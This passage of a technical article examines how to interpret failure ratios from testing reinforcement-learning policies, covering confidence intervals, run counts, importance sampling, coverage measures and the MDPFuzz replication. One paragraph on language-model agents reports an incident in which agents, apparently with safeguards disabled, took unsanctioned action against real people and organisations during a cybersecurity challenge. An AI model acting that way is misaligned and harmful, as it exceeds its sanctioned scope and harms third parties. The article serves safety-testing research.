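The right calculation also depends on the question. Repeated executions make the answer more precise if we only want to know how often this policy fails this suite, because the test cases are then fixed, but they help much less if we want to know about similar dangers elsewhere. For that broader question, even the wider interval is too narrow for the Mario suite, because all the boundary states lie on one path and are not a random sample of the level's dangers.

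A p-value can have the same weakness. For the gridworld repair, Tappler and colleagues report p < 0.01 but don't name the test. If the original ratio was 0.016, comparing 80 failures in 5,000 executions with 31 in another 5,000 would give a p-value far below 0.01. That would be evidence that one repaired policy did better than one original policy on this suite. Showing that the repair method works in general would require counting each repair as one observation and including several original agents.

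### Five pairs can't reach p = 0.05

Kang and colleagues compared fuzzers with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and called a difference significant if p was below 0.05. The test ranks the differences between paired results by size, then adds up the ranks of the differences that favour each method. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to favour one as the other.

Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. The evidence is strongest when all five differences favour the same method, which happens in 2 of the 32 patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32 = 0.0625, however large the differences are. The researchers also corrected for multiple comparisons, and this correction can't reduce a p-value.

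With five campaigns per fuzzer, an exact two-sided test in a single environment could not have found a significant difference. Yet Kang and colleagues sort the six methods into five groups by the number of crashes they found, with MDPFuzz alone in the top group. They give one grouping for all three environments, so they probably combined the data into 15 pairs, though they don't explain how. The smallest possible p-value with 15 pairs is 0.00006. A one-sided test, which can reach 0.031 with five pairs, or an approximate formula for the p-value could also have produced significant results.

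Combining the environments would give Bipedal Walker a lot of influence. MDPFuzz found thousands more crashes than random testing there, and a little over a hundred more in each of the other two, so the five differences from Bipedal Walker would probably have the five highest ranks. Those ranks add up to 65 out of a total of 120.

The published means and standard deviations allow a separate calculation for each environment, using t intervals for the difference:

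| Environment | MDPFuzz's lead over random testing in unique valid crashes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 130 | −68 to 328 |
| Bipedal Walker | 3,919 | 2,570 to 5,270 |
| CARLA | 134 | −65 to 333 |

Only the interval for Bipedal Walker excludes zero. MDPFuzz may well be better in the other two environments, but five campaigns are too few to be confident that it finds more crashes there. In CARLA, the evidence is a little stronger for the failure ratio, where MDPFuzz leads by 8.6 points, with an interval of about 0.6 to 16.6.

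The evidence for QDFuzz is weaker still. It came second in CARLA with 195 crashes, against 157 for random testing, and Kang and colleagues conclude from this that random testing becomes less effective in large search spaces. Their conclusion may be right, but the interval for the difference of 38 crashes runs from about −127 to 203, so QDFuzz's second place could easily be due to chance.

### How many runs are enough?

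Much of the current advice comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They studied game scores, not safety failures, but both are hard to estimate from a few training runs. Researchers usually trained each agent only 3 to 10 times because training takes so much computing time. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor.

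To find out how reliable results from so few runs are, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of these runs and calculated the results a researcher would have reported from each set. The median score over the games, a common way to compare algorithms, varied so much that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many considered enough. The published scores may even have ranked one algorithm above a better one.

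They recommend publishing the results of every run and reporting intervals instead of single numbers. They advise against dividing results into significant and not significant, since a study with few runs can easily miss a real difference. They also warn that fixing the random seeds doesn't solve the problem. It may make a result easier to reproduce, but we still don't know what would happen with other seeds.

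Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the bootstrap, which is less suitable for failure ratios. It draws new sets from the existing runs many thousands of times, recalculates the mean for each set and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works well when there are many games to combine. They note that it is less useful for one task with few runs, and a failure ratio in one environment usually comes from one task with few runs. With five runs, the bootstrap interval for a mean is typically about 60% as wide as the t interval.

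They also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the scores. For safety, the runs it leaves out may be the most important. If nine retrained policies have a failure ratio of 0.01 and the tenth has 0.3, the ordinary mean is 0.039, but the interquartile mean is 0.01 because it leaves out the tenth policy.

Researchers still disagree about the right number of runs, partly because it depends on how much the runs vary. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe training methods, measured how the confidence intervals narrowed as they added training seeds. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and the researchers chose ten. The t interval follows the same pattern. For MDPFuzz in CARLA, assuming a standard deviation of 6.4 points:

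| Campaigns | Half-width of the 95% t interval (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 1.8 |

Five campaigns are much better than three, but they can still leave an interval too wide for the decision at hand. It is better to start from the smallest difference that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d between two methods at the 5% level, each method needs about

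15.7 × s²/d²

runs, if s is the standard deviation between runs for both. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning for language models, gives figures that match this formula with a standard deviation of 5 points: 16 runs per method for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. It also warns against using the wrong standard deviation. The formula needs the spread between complete, independent runs, and the spread between the test results within one run is no substitute.

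If two fuzzers vary as much as MDPFuzz did in CARLA, detecting a 5-point difference between them would take about 26 campaigns each. Confirming QDFuzz's 2.4-point lead over random testing, if it is real, would take about 53 campaigns for each method. At 12 hours per campaign, each method would need almost a month of computing.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. *Temporal-Causal Inference* starts every version of its agent from the same 50 random seeds and compares the versions seed by seed. Testers can similarly give two policies the same test cases. Suppose each policy fails 5% of 2,000 random tests, and four fifths of each policy's failures are in situations where the other also fails. With separate suites, the difference between their ratios has a standard deviation of 0.69 points. With a shared suite it is 0.32, because tests that both policies fail do not affect the difference. As before,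 the suite must not come from one policy's failures.

### What to put in the report

A reader needs the following information to interpret a failure ratio and its uncertainty:

- what changed between runs (the executions, the test cases, the search or the trained policy) and what stayed the same;
- how many runs there were, how many test cases each had, and how many times the tester executed each one;
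- the ratio from every run, which takes only one line for five runs;
- whether the number after "±" is a standard deviation, a standard error or half of a confidence interval, and whether it is in percentage points or a percentage of the mean;
- how the researchers calculated any interval, and what they treated as one independent observation;
- for a small suite, the failures in each test case and each run;
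- for a comparison, the size of the difference with its own interval, the name of any significance test, and how the researchers paired or combined the data.

For MDPFuzz in CARLA, this could read: "We tested one policy in five 12-hour campaigns with different random seeds. Each campaign had about 1,900 tests, each run once. Unique valid crashes made up 15.2% of the tests on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points between campaigns and a 95% t interval of 7% to 23% for the mean. We did not retrain the policy." The five individual ratios should follow, because readers can't tell from the mean and standard deviation whether all the campaigns differed or one found far more crashes than the other four.

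## Does the ratio say how often the policy will fail in use?

A failure ratio describes only the kinds of situation that the tests contained, even if its confidence interval is narrow. It matches the frequency of failure in use only if the tests contain each kind of situation as often as it arises in use, or if the tester corrects for the difference.

Let u(s) be the share of episodes in use that involve situation s, and let f(s) again be the probability that the policy fails there. If each episode counts under one situation, the probability of failure per episode is the sum over all situations of

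u(s) × f(s)

This is the sum for a test generator with u in place of g, the share of tests that the generator places in s.

Here is an invented example with two parking policies. Each drive contains at most one dangerous situation, and neither policy ever fails anywhere else.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure ratio in dangerous situations | 38% | 10% |
| Drives with a dangerous situation | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
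| Drives that end in a crash | 1 in about 5,300 | 1 in 1,000 |

Policy A has almost four times B's failure ratio but crashes about a fifth as often, because it drives slowly and keeps away from pillars. A test that starts beside the pillar doesn't capture this behaviour. The 38% failure ratio that Tappler and colleagues measured for one Mario agent also comes from tests that start in danger, so it isn't the agent's failure rate per game.

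The share u is often harder to estimate than f. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) covers ways of testing machines under software control, such as cars and aircraft. It assumes a probability model of the environment, which testers build from expert knowledge or data. Any error in this model carries over to the result. If policy A really meets danger in one drive in 500, it crashes four times as often as the table shows, and more tests beside the pillar would not reveal the mistake. The simulator can also give the wrong f, for instance if its tyres grip better than real ones.

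### Is 38% bad if danger is rare?

Tappler and colleagues hold that a safe agent "should not violate safety regardless of the situation it faces". They exclude states that no policy can escape, so they require the agent to stay safe in every situation where some policy could. By this standard, policy A has a serious defect, even if it rarely appears.

One reason to take this view is that u can change after testing ends. Suppose both policies are used in an older car park with ramps so narrow that any car gets into a dangerous situation in one drive in 20. Policy A now crashes in 1.9% of its drives and B in 0.5%, so B is now the safer one, although neither policy has changed. Careless drivers, or someone who wants to cause a crash, can also force a car into situations that it would have avoided by itself.

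However, Corso and colleagues point out that for many machines nobody can design a system that never violates a safety property. In those cases, the probability of failure is a useful measure of safety and matters for certification. A standard that allows no failures would reject both parking policies without showing which is better for a particular car park. It would also treat a crash that happens once a century the same as one that happens every week.

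If a better driver could have avoided those crashes, the ratio of 38% shows that policy A needs repair. The ratio alone is not enough to decide whether the car may drive in the meantime, which requires an estimate of u or tests that sample the situations of ordinary use.

### What do 1,000 passes prove?

The simplest way to sample ordinary use is to let the policy do its normal job and count the failures, though a good policy may produce none.

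No failures in n tests doesn't mean that the failure probability p is zero. A policy with failure probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So p is about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
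|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The upper end of a 95% Wilson interval is slightly higher, at about 3.8/n, because that interval is two-sided.

A Bayesian calculation, which Corso and colleagues also describe, starts with a belief about p and updates it after each test. If the tester initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, n passes lead to almost the same bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). Hoeffding's inequality, which they also suggest, works badly for rare failures. It bounds the risk of error by 2e^(−2np²), so showing that p is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 18 billion passes instead of 300,000. The inequality covers any quantity between 0 and 1 and doesn't use the fact that results vary little when failures are rare.

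The 3/n rule holds only for independent tests of one unchanged policy, and it bounds the failure probability for the mix of situations the tests came from. A thousand passed tests at the same pillar give little evidence of how often the policy will fail in the rest of the car park. If the developers retrain the policy after a crash, they have to restart the count from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different policy.

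### Measuring a rare failure

The same calculation gives the number of episodes needed to see a rare failure. If a policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, a tester needs about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Estimating the rate takes many more. With n independent tests, the standard error of the ratio is √(p(1 − p)/n). Divided by p, this is close to

1/√(n × p)

In n tests with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is n × p, and the relative error depends only on that number. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 failures, which would take 10 million tests if the policy fails once in 100,000. If each test takes 18 seconds, as in the CARLA experiments by Kang and colleagues, one simulator would need two months to run 300,000 tests and almost six years to run 10 million.

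Testing is even harder on real roads. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident that is the car's fault outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They say the company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles before it could be reasonably confident that driving is worth the risk. For 95% confidence, the company would need 300 million miles without such an accident, by the 3/n rule.

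### Three different tasks

Most generators used to test policies are designed to produce failures quickly. Corso and colleagues call this *falsification* and distinguish it from *most-likely failure analysis*, which searches for the failure with the highest probability in use, and *failure probability estimation*, which adds up the probability of all failures.

Suppose a parking policy crashes in a flooded corner, which it encounters in one drive in a million, and behind a delivery van, which it encounters in two drives in a million. It also crashes in 500 combinations of tight slot and moving traffic, each of which arises once in 10 million drives. Falsification may stop after finding the flooded corner, while most-likely failure analysis finds the van. The total failure probability is 53 in a million, and the 500 combinations account for 50 of that. Fixing only the most likely failure would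 therefore remove less than 4% of the risk.

A method for one of these tasks may do badly at another. A falsifier can reasonably keep searching the same promising region, but estimating the total probability of failure requires sampling every kind of failure that contributes to it.

### Correcting for difficult tests

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on difficult situations and still estimate the failure probability in use. It gives each failure a weight equal to its situation's share in use divided by its share in the tests. With n tests in situations s₁, …, sₙ, the estimate is the average

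P̂ = (1/n) × [w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ], where wᵢ = u(sᵢ)/g(sᵢ)

and cᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes.

In the earlier car park, where 5% of situations are hard and the failure probability in use is 0.0295, a generator that takes half its tests from the hard situations gives these expected results in 1,000 tests:

| | Tests | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 5 | 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 | 9.5 |
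| Hard | 500 | 200 | 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 205 | | 29.5 |

The unweighted ratio is 0.205, but the weighted estimate is 29.5/1,000 = 0.0295, as it should be.

Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least if g(s) is proportional to u(s) × √f(s). In this car park, that means a quarter of the tests should use hard situations, rather than half. The tester then needs about half as many tests as with random sampling to get the same precision. The saving can be much greater when failures are rare and confined to a few situations.

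Corso and colleagues give a different optimum, in which the tester samples only failures, in proportion to their probability in use. This would make the variance zero. The two results agree if the tester controls all the randomness, because every situation then has a failure probability of 0 or 1, and taking the square root changes neither number. Neither optimum is available in practice, because the tester would have to know f everywhere, and would then have no need to test.

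### When the weights go wrong

Suppose the tester is so sure that failures happen in hard situations that they run 99.9% of the tests there. Each easy test now has a weight of 0.95/0.001 = 950. A campaign of 1,000 tests contains about one easy test, which usually passes, so about 99% of campaigns give an estimate near 0.02, a third too low. In the remaining 1%, an easy test fails and adds 950/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.97. The average over many campaigns is still 0.0295, but a single campaign will almost always give an estimate that is too low or far too high.

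According to Corso and colleagues, very large weights and an effective sample size far below the real number of tests are warning signs. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. With one easy test among the 1,000, the result is about 1.1.

But this check can miss the problem. About 37% of the campaigns contain no easy test. In those campaigns, every weight is 0.05 and the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible value. The tester can still notice the problem, because the weights should average about 1 over all the tests, including passes.

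If g is zero in a situation where the policy can fail, no weighting can make up for the missing tests. The boundary suites for Mario start on or near a single path, so they can't give a failure probability for a whole level. The 15.19% ratio that MDPFuzz produced in CARLA can't be converted into a failure probability either, unless someone works out how likely each start was under the fuzzer and how likely it would be on the road.

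### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Uesato and colleagues had a way to choose g for policies that hardly ever fail. An agent fails much more often early in training, and they assumed that it does so in ways related to its later failures. They therefore trained a neural network on records from training to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. The tester then uses the prediction f̂(s) for the final agent:

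1. Draw a starting situation at random from the environment's own distribution.
2. Accept it with probability √f̂(s), or else draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted start. If it fails, add 1/√f̂(s) to a running total.
4. After all the tests, divide the total by the number of tests and multiply it by the average of √f̂(s) over many new random starts.

A start with a predicted failure probability of 0.01 has a 10% chance of acceptance, and one with 0.25 has a 50% chance. The estimate can be right on average even if the predictions are inaccurate, as long as they stay above zero. If they are all too high by the same factor, that factor cancels out.

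To find a single failure, the researchers instead drew many starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest prediction, and repeated this until it failed. They tried both methods on the racing agents and on simulated humanoids that had to stay standing:

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
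| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The failure-rate estimates only had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Even so, estimating the humanoid's failure rate by random testing took more episodes than training the humanoid, which took fewer than 300,000.

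For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure over 3,000 times as fast, but it made estimating the failure rate only 34 times as fast. A search for failures can keep going back to the worst starting conditions, but estimating the rate also requires accounting for the less obvious failures.

The predictor also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

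All this depends on how closely the early failures resemble the later ones. When Xu and colleagues reran another humanoid agent from logged starts, the final agent passed more than half of the starts it had failed during training. A predictor can still work if the failures stay in the same general region. But if it underestimates the risk of some dangerous starts, the estimated failure rate will vary widely and, with few tests, will often be too low, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They could check their humanoid estimates against 20 million ordinary episodes, but a tester who can run that many doesn't need a predictor.

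A suggested safeguard is to run random tests alongside the guided ones. If the random tests produce several failures, the tester uses their failure ratio. Otherwise, the tester uses the weighted estimate from the guided tests. This at most doubles the number of tests that random testing alone would need.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another method, multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It dates from 1951, and Corso and colleagues report that Norden and others applied it to driving policies in 2019.

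For the parking car, the stages could be coming within 2 metres of an obstacle, then within 1 metre, 50 centimetres and 20 centimetres, and finally hitting it. If one drive in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the drives that reach each stage also reaches the next, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The tester simulates ordinary drives, keeps those that came closest to an obstacle, makes slightly changed copies of them and repeats the process for the next stage.

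If the tests at each stage were independent, 4,500 per stage, or 22,500 in total, would give a relative standard error of 10%. Random testing would need 10 million. The number actually needed is higher than 22,500 because copies of the same drive resemble each other.

The method starts from ordinary drives, so it accounts for how often the policy gets into danger as well as what it does there. But it needs a score for how close each episode came to failure. Uesato and colleagues worked only with whether the agent had failed, and they developed their predictor partly because older methods do poorly without such a score.

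### Language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that act as agents, and the failure ratios of these agents depend just as much on the test conditions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, or 8.2% (95% Wilson interval about 4.5% to 14%). Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and the other five models had none in 44 runs, so a different mix of models would have given a different overall ratio. The interval assumes independent runs, but some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and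 switched off safeguards that the public versions have, so the ratio can't be applied to ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later restarted the model from one point in the record of the incident, and that it began the attack again in 83% of these runs. Like the 38% for Mario, that figure applies only once the agent is already in the situation.

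## How many of a policy's failures does a finite test suite reach?

The share of a policy's failures that a test suite reaches is the number of failing situations in the suite divided by the number that exist. Testers know the first number but almost never the second. They can't reuse an old count either, because retraining changes where the policy fails.

In a very small task, a tester can come close to trying every starting state, as Mazouni and Gotlieb did with a policy for Lunar Lander. In their version, starts differ only in the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft, and they ran the policy from 4 million evenly spaced combinations of the two. It failed in about 0.5% of them, or roughly 20,000. A suite of 5,000 starts drawn at random from the 4 million would contain about 25 of those failures, or 1 in 800.

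Four million tests can cover every combination of 2,000 values for each of two numbers. Cart Pole has four numbers, so testing 2,000 values of each would take 16 trillion tests. The CARLA task used by Kang and colleagues has 66 numbers, and testing only two values of each would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ tests.

The share also depends on whether the tester counts failing starts or kinds of failure. The failing starts in Lunar Lander cluster in certain regions, so many of them probably come from the same weakness. A suite that contains 1 in 800 of the failing starts could still include most kinds of failure.

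### Tests that stay near one path

The boundary suites for Mario take all their dangerous places from a single reference trace. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the STARLA paper, argues that this method needs a trace that solves the task and contains boundary states leading to every unsafe state. Such a trace may be hard to find, and in a complex environment the tests may miss some dangers.

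This criticism overstates what the method needs. Tappler and colleagues claim only that the search finds some of the boundary states, and the method can work with those. But the criticism does apply to the result, because the failure ratio leaves out every danger the search missed. On Mario's third level, for example, repaired agents passed nearly all the tests but kept failing at a place where there were no tests.

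The STARLA researchers also point out that the search takes a long time when there are many actions. Tappler and colleagues gave the search only two actions, so it never explores places that Mario can reach only by running left.

The interval and action coverage suites add tests close to each boundary state, and the random actions introduced in 2024 can push the policy into states it would normally avoid. But all the tests start on or near the same path.

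A tester could get several reference traces by repeating the search with the actions in a different order each time. If one search finds a particular boundary state with probability 0.3, at least one of five independent searches finds it with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. More searches don't help find a boundary state on a route that the search can never take.

### Counting visited states

Another way to widen the tests is to look for new states directly. When Tappler and colleagues fuzzed the reference trace, they gave each list of actions a fitness of

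2 × coverage + 1.5 × positive reward + 1 × (1 − negative reward)

with every term scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The coverage term is the number of states that no earlier generation had visited, divided by the highest such number in the current generation. If three lists reach 40, 25 and 10 new states, their coverage terms are 1, 0.625 and 0.25. (The printed formula has the two sets of states the wrong way round and would count old states that the list missed. The description in words is probably what the researchers meant.)

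They used the fuzzed traces to compare rewards, but started their safety tests on or near the reference trace. Starting safety tests from the fuzzed traces as well would spread the tests over more of the level.

A count of visited states means little without a total, and in a game seen through screen images almost every state is new. Testers therefore group similar states. STARLA collected such groups from both training and random executions of the agent, but new groups still appeared when the agent ran again. On average, 8 out of 93 groups were new in Mountain Car and 209 out of 1,035, about a fifth, were new in Cart Pole, even though four numbers describe Cart Pole's whole state.

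The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes some simpler measures. State boundary coverage records whether the tests reach the limits of the state space. K-multisection state coverage divides the states into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Both measures have versions for actions.

A test suite can score high and still leave many combinations of conditions untested. Suppose a tester divides a car's position and speed into ten sections each and counts the sections separately. Ten tests can reach all twenty sections, for a score of 100%, but only 10 of the 100 combinations of position and speed. If the car crashes only when moving fast near the pillar, those tests may well miss the crash.

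*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) more cautiously calls its measure "Approximate Pseudo-Coverage". A higher value is better, but the measure doesn't give the share of the state space that the tests have covered.

There is little evidence on whether visiting more states leads to more failures. Kang and colleagues attribute SeqDivFuzz's low number of crashes to its reliance on state coverage. But SeqDivFuzz also stops tests early and runs out of starting situations, and either could explain the low number just as well.

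### Counting active neurons

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. For neural networks, the closest equivalent is neuron coverage. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a number, and a neuron counts as active if its number is high enough. Neuron coverage is

number of neurons that were active / total number of neurons

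either at one moment or over a whole set of episodes.

In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) measured neuron coverage for two networks that learned Mountain Car. They trained each network five times for 1,000 episodes and ran 20 test episodes after every training episode in which the car reached the top.

| | Network A | Network B |
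|---|---|---|
| Neurons active at some point in training, on average | 95% | 86% |
| Test episodes in which the car reached the top | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between neuron coverage and reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

The network with more active neurons did worse, and higher coverage did not go with higher reward in either network. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage isn't enough to judge such networks.

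However, a tester wants to know whether tests that activate more neurons find more failures. In Mountain Car the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the top, so a low reward means a slow or failed attempt. The correlation of −0.56 therefore links high coverage to bad episodes, which could be useful to a tester. But the correlations seem to come from training, when the agent tries many random actions. Those actions could both activate more neurons and lower the reward, without any direct link between the two.

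Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared 2,095 test suites for networks that classify images or steer a car from camera images. In most of their experiments, test suites with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects. These networks process one image at a time, so the result may not apply to a policy that makes a long series of decisions.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber tested an agent that plays Super Mario Bros. They learned a Markov decision process as a model for choosing test cases and compared several selection methods. The better methods found more failures without producing high neuron coverage. This is the most relevant evidence here, although it comes from a single game.

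Neuron coverage may work poorly because it records only whether a neuron was active. A neuron that helps the car brake may be active whether the car brakes in time or too late. In small networks, coverage also has little room to increase once most neurons have been active. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which introduced CureFuzz, also notes the doubts about neuron coverage.

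### How MDPFuzz measures coverage

MDPFuzz looks at the whole sequence of states in an episode and estimates how familiar it is. For an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁, its coverage value is

d = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁)] × … × [p(sₘ₋₂, sₘ₋₁)/p(sₘ₋₂)]

Here p is a probability density that is high where earlier tests often led and low where they seldom did. Each fraction estimates how common it is for one state to follow the other. A low d means the episode was unfamiliar. If d is below a threshold, usually 0.01, MDPFuzz adds the starting situation to its pool even if the reward didn't fall.

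Suppose a short parking episode has p(s₀) = 0.8 and two fractions of 0.5 and 0.6. Then d = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the episode counts as familiar. If the car instead ends in a corner it has rarely visited and the last fraction is 0.02, d is 0.008, so the fuzzer keeps the starting state for further changes.

MDPFuzz estimates the densities with two Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. One model covers single states and the other covers pairs of successive states.

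The formula has a problem with long episodes. Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1. Over 300 steps, fractions of 1.1 multiply to about 3 × 10¹², while fractions of 0.9 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A small difference in the fractions can therefore make a whole episode look extremely familiar or extremely new. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were either close to zero or extremely large, and that changing the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference.

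Unlike the published formula, the one in the original program replaced every fraction above 1 with 1, so each additional step could lower d but never raise it. Length alone therefore tended to make episodes look newer.

### The replication of MDPFuzz

Pang and colleagues developed MDPFuzz and reported in 2022 that it found more failures than the same fuzzer without coverage. Mazouni and Gotlieb checked this claim by repairing and rerunning the original program, then writing a new one from the published description.

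| | Original program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4 | 7 |
| Limit per campaign | 12 hours (24 for CARLA) | 5,000 tests |
| Campaigns per method | 3 | 5 (3 for CARLA) |
| Comparison with random testing | No | Yes |
| Result without coverage | More failures in 3 of the 4 tasks | At least as many failures in all 7 tasks |

The four original tasks were Bipedal Walker, CARLA, aircraft collision avoidance, and a task in which several agents navigate together. The new ones were Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a taxi that picks up passengers on a grid.

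Besides the bugs in storing and changing starts, Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the navigation task never used the slightly changed starts that were supposed to measure sensitivity. Fixing only the storage bug would have made every sensitivity zero. With the bugs left in place, the navigation results resembled the original ones, so they think the bugs were already there during the original study.

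The original comparison may also have been unfair. The published program included a version without coverage for only one of the four tasks, and this version still calculated the coverage values without using them. If Pang and colleagues made all their comparisons this way, the simpler fuzzer spent much of its 12 hours on these calculations. When Mazouni and Gotlieb removed them, the fuzzer usually needed less than 6 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12.

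The new program gave every method the same number of tests, so speed alone doesn't explain the differences in results. The fuzzer without coverage found 2.75 times as many failures as the full MDPFuzz in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in CARLA. The other differences were small. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 combinations of the coverage model's other two settings and found none that was best overall.

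Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, but in Lunar Lander all three methods did about equally well. This surprised the researchers, because their map of 4 million starts showed dense regions of failure that a fuzzer should have been able to exploit.

The CARLA results are less certain than the rest. The original program found more failures with coverage than without it, while the new one found fewer, and each ran only three campaigns per method.

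### What the replication says about coverage

The replication is good evidence that this coverage measure doesn't help this fuzzer find more failures. A likely reason is that the measure adds unfamiliar starts to the pool even if the policy handles them easily, so the fuzzer spends less of its time on starts where the reward is falling.

But counting failures can't show whether coverage helps a fuzzer find *different* failures, which is what coverage was meant to do. Suppose one fuzzer finds 133 crashes at one junction and another finds 100 crashes across ten junctions. The first has found 33% more failures, but the second has revealed more of what is wrong with the policy.

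Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the failures in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. In four tasks, all three methods produced failures spread over the same areas. In CARLA and the navigation task, random testing found widely scattered failures, while both fuzzers found failures concentrated in particular groups. So the coverage measure doesn't seem to have made the failures in these two tasks much more varied. The plots are only rough evidence, though, because in CARLA they reduce 406 dimensions to two.

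The result also doesn't show that every coverage measure is useless. A measure that guides a search poorly can still help a tester notice afterward that no test has taken the car up a ramp.

### Many crashes of the same kind

Kang and colleagues measured variety by grouping similar crashes. They first compressed the data to fewer dimensions, then sorted the crashes into clusters and counted them. *Input diversity* is the number of clusters among the starting situations that led to crashes. *Output diversity* is the number of clusters among the paths that the agent took before crashing. The table gives averages over five campaigns:

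| Generator | Bipedal Walker, input | Bipedal Walker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the least variety in how the car crashed in CARLA, but in Bipedal Walker its output diversity was almost as high as that of random testing.

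Kang and colleagues used a version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication, which had found the simpler fuzzer more effective. If their version also left out the coverage measure, this might partly explain the low variety in CARLA, but they didn't compare the two versions.

The two kinds of diversity often differ. In Bipedal Walker, the crashes SeqDivFuzz found came from eight groups of starting situations but followed only two groups of paths. The robot can start on many kinds of ground and still fall in the same way.

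To check whether the clusters reflect real differences, Kang and colleagues examined four falls in Bipedal Walker. In two falls from one cluster, the robot moved slowly, lost its footing and fell forwards, while in two from another it fell backwards. This suggests that the clusters do reflect real differences, but four falls are very few out of thousands.

The cluster counts also have a minimum, which is probably 2.0. Kang and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which requires at least two clusters because it compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. Of the 36 averages in the study, 20 are exactly 2.0, with no variation between campaigns. In Mountain Car, for example, every method has an output diversity of 2.0, so we can't use this measure to determine which method found more kinds of failure.

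Tests can cover a wide range of starts and still get a low count. Random testing draws its starts from the whole range, but its input diversity is 2.0 in both environments. If the failing starts form one large, even cloud, a clustering method finds no natural groups. A fuzzer that found crashes in eight small, separate spots would score higher while covering much less of the cloud.

### Do different methods find different failures?

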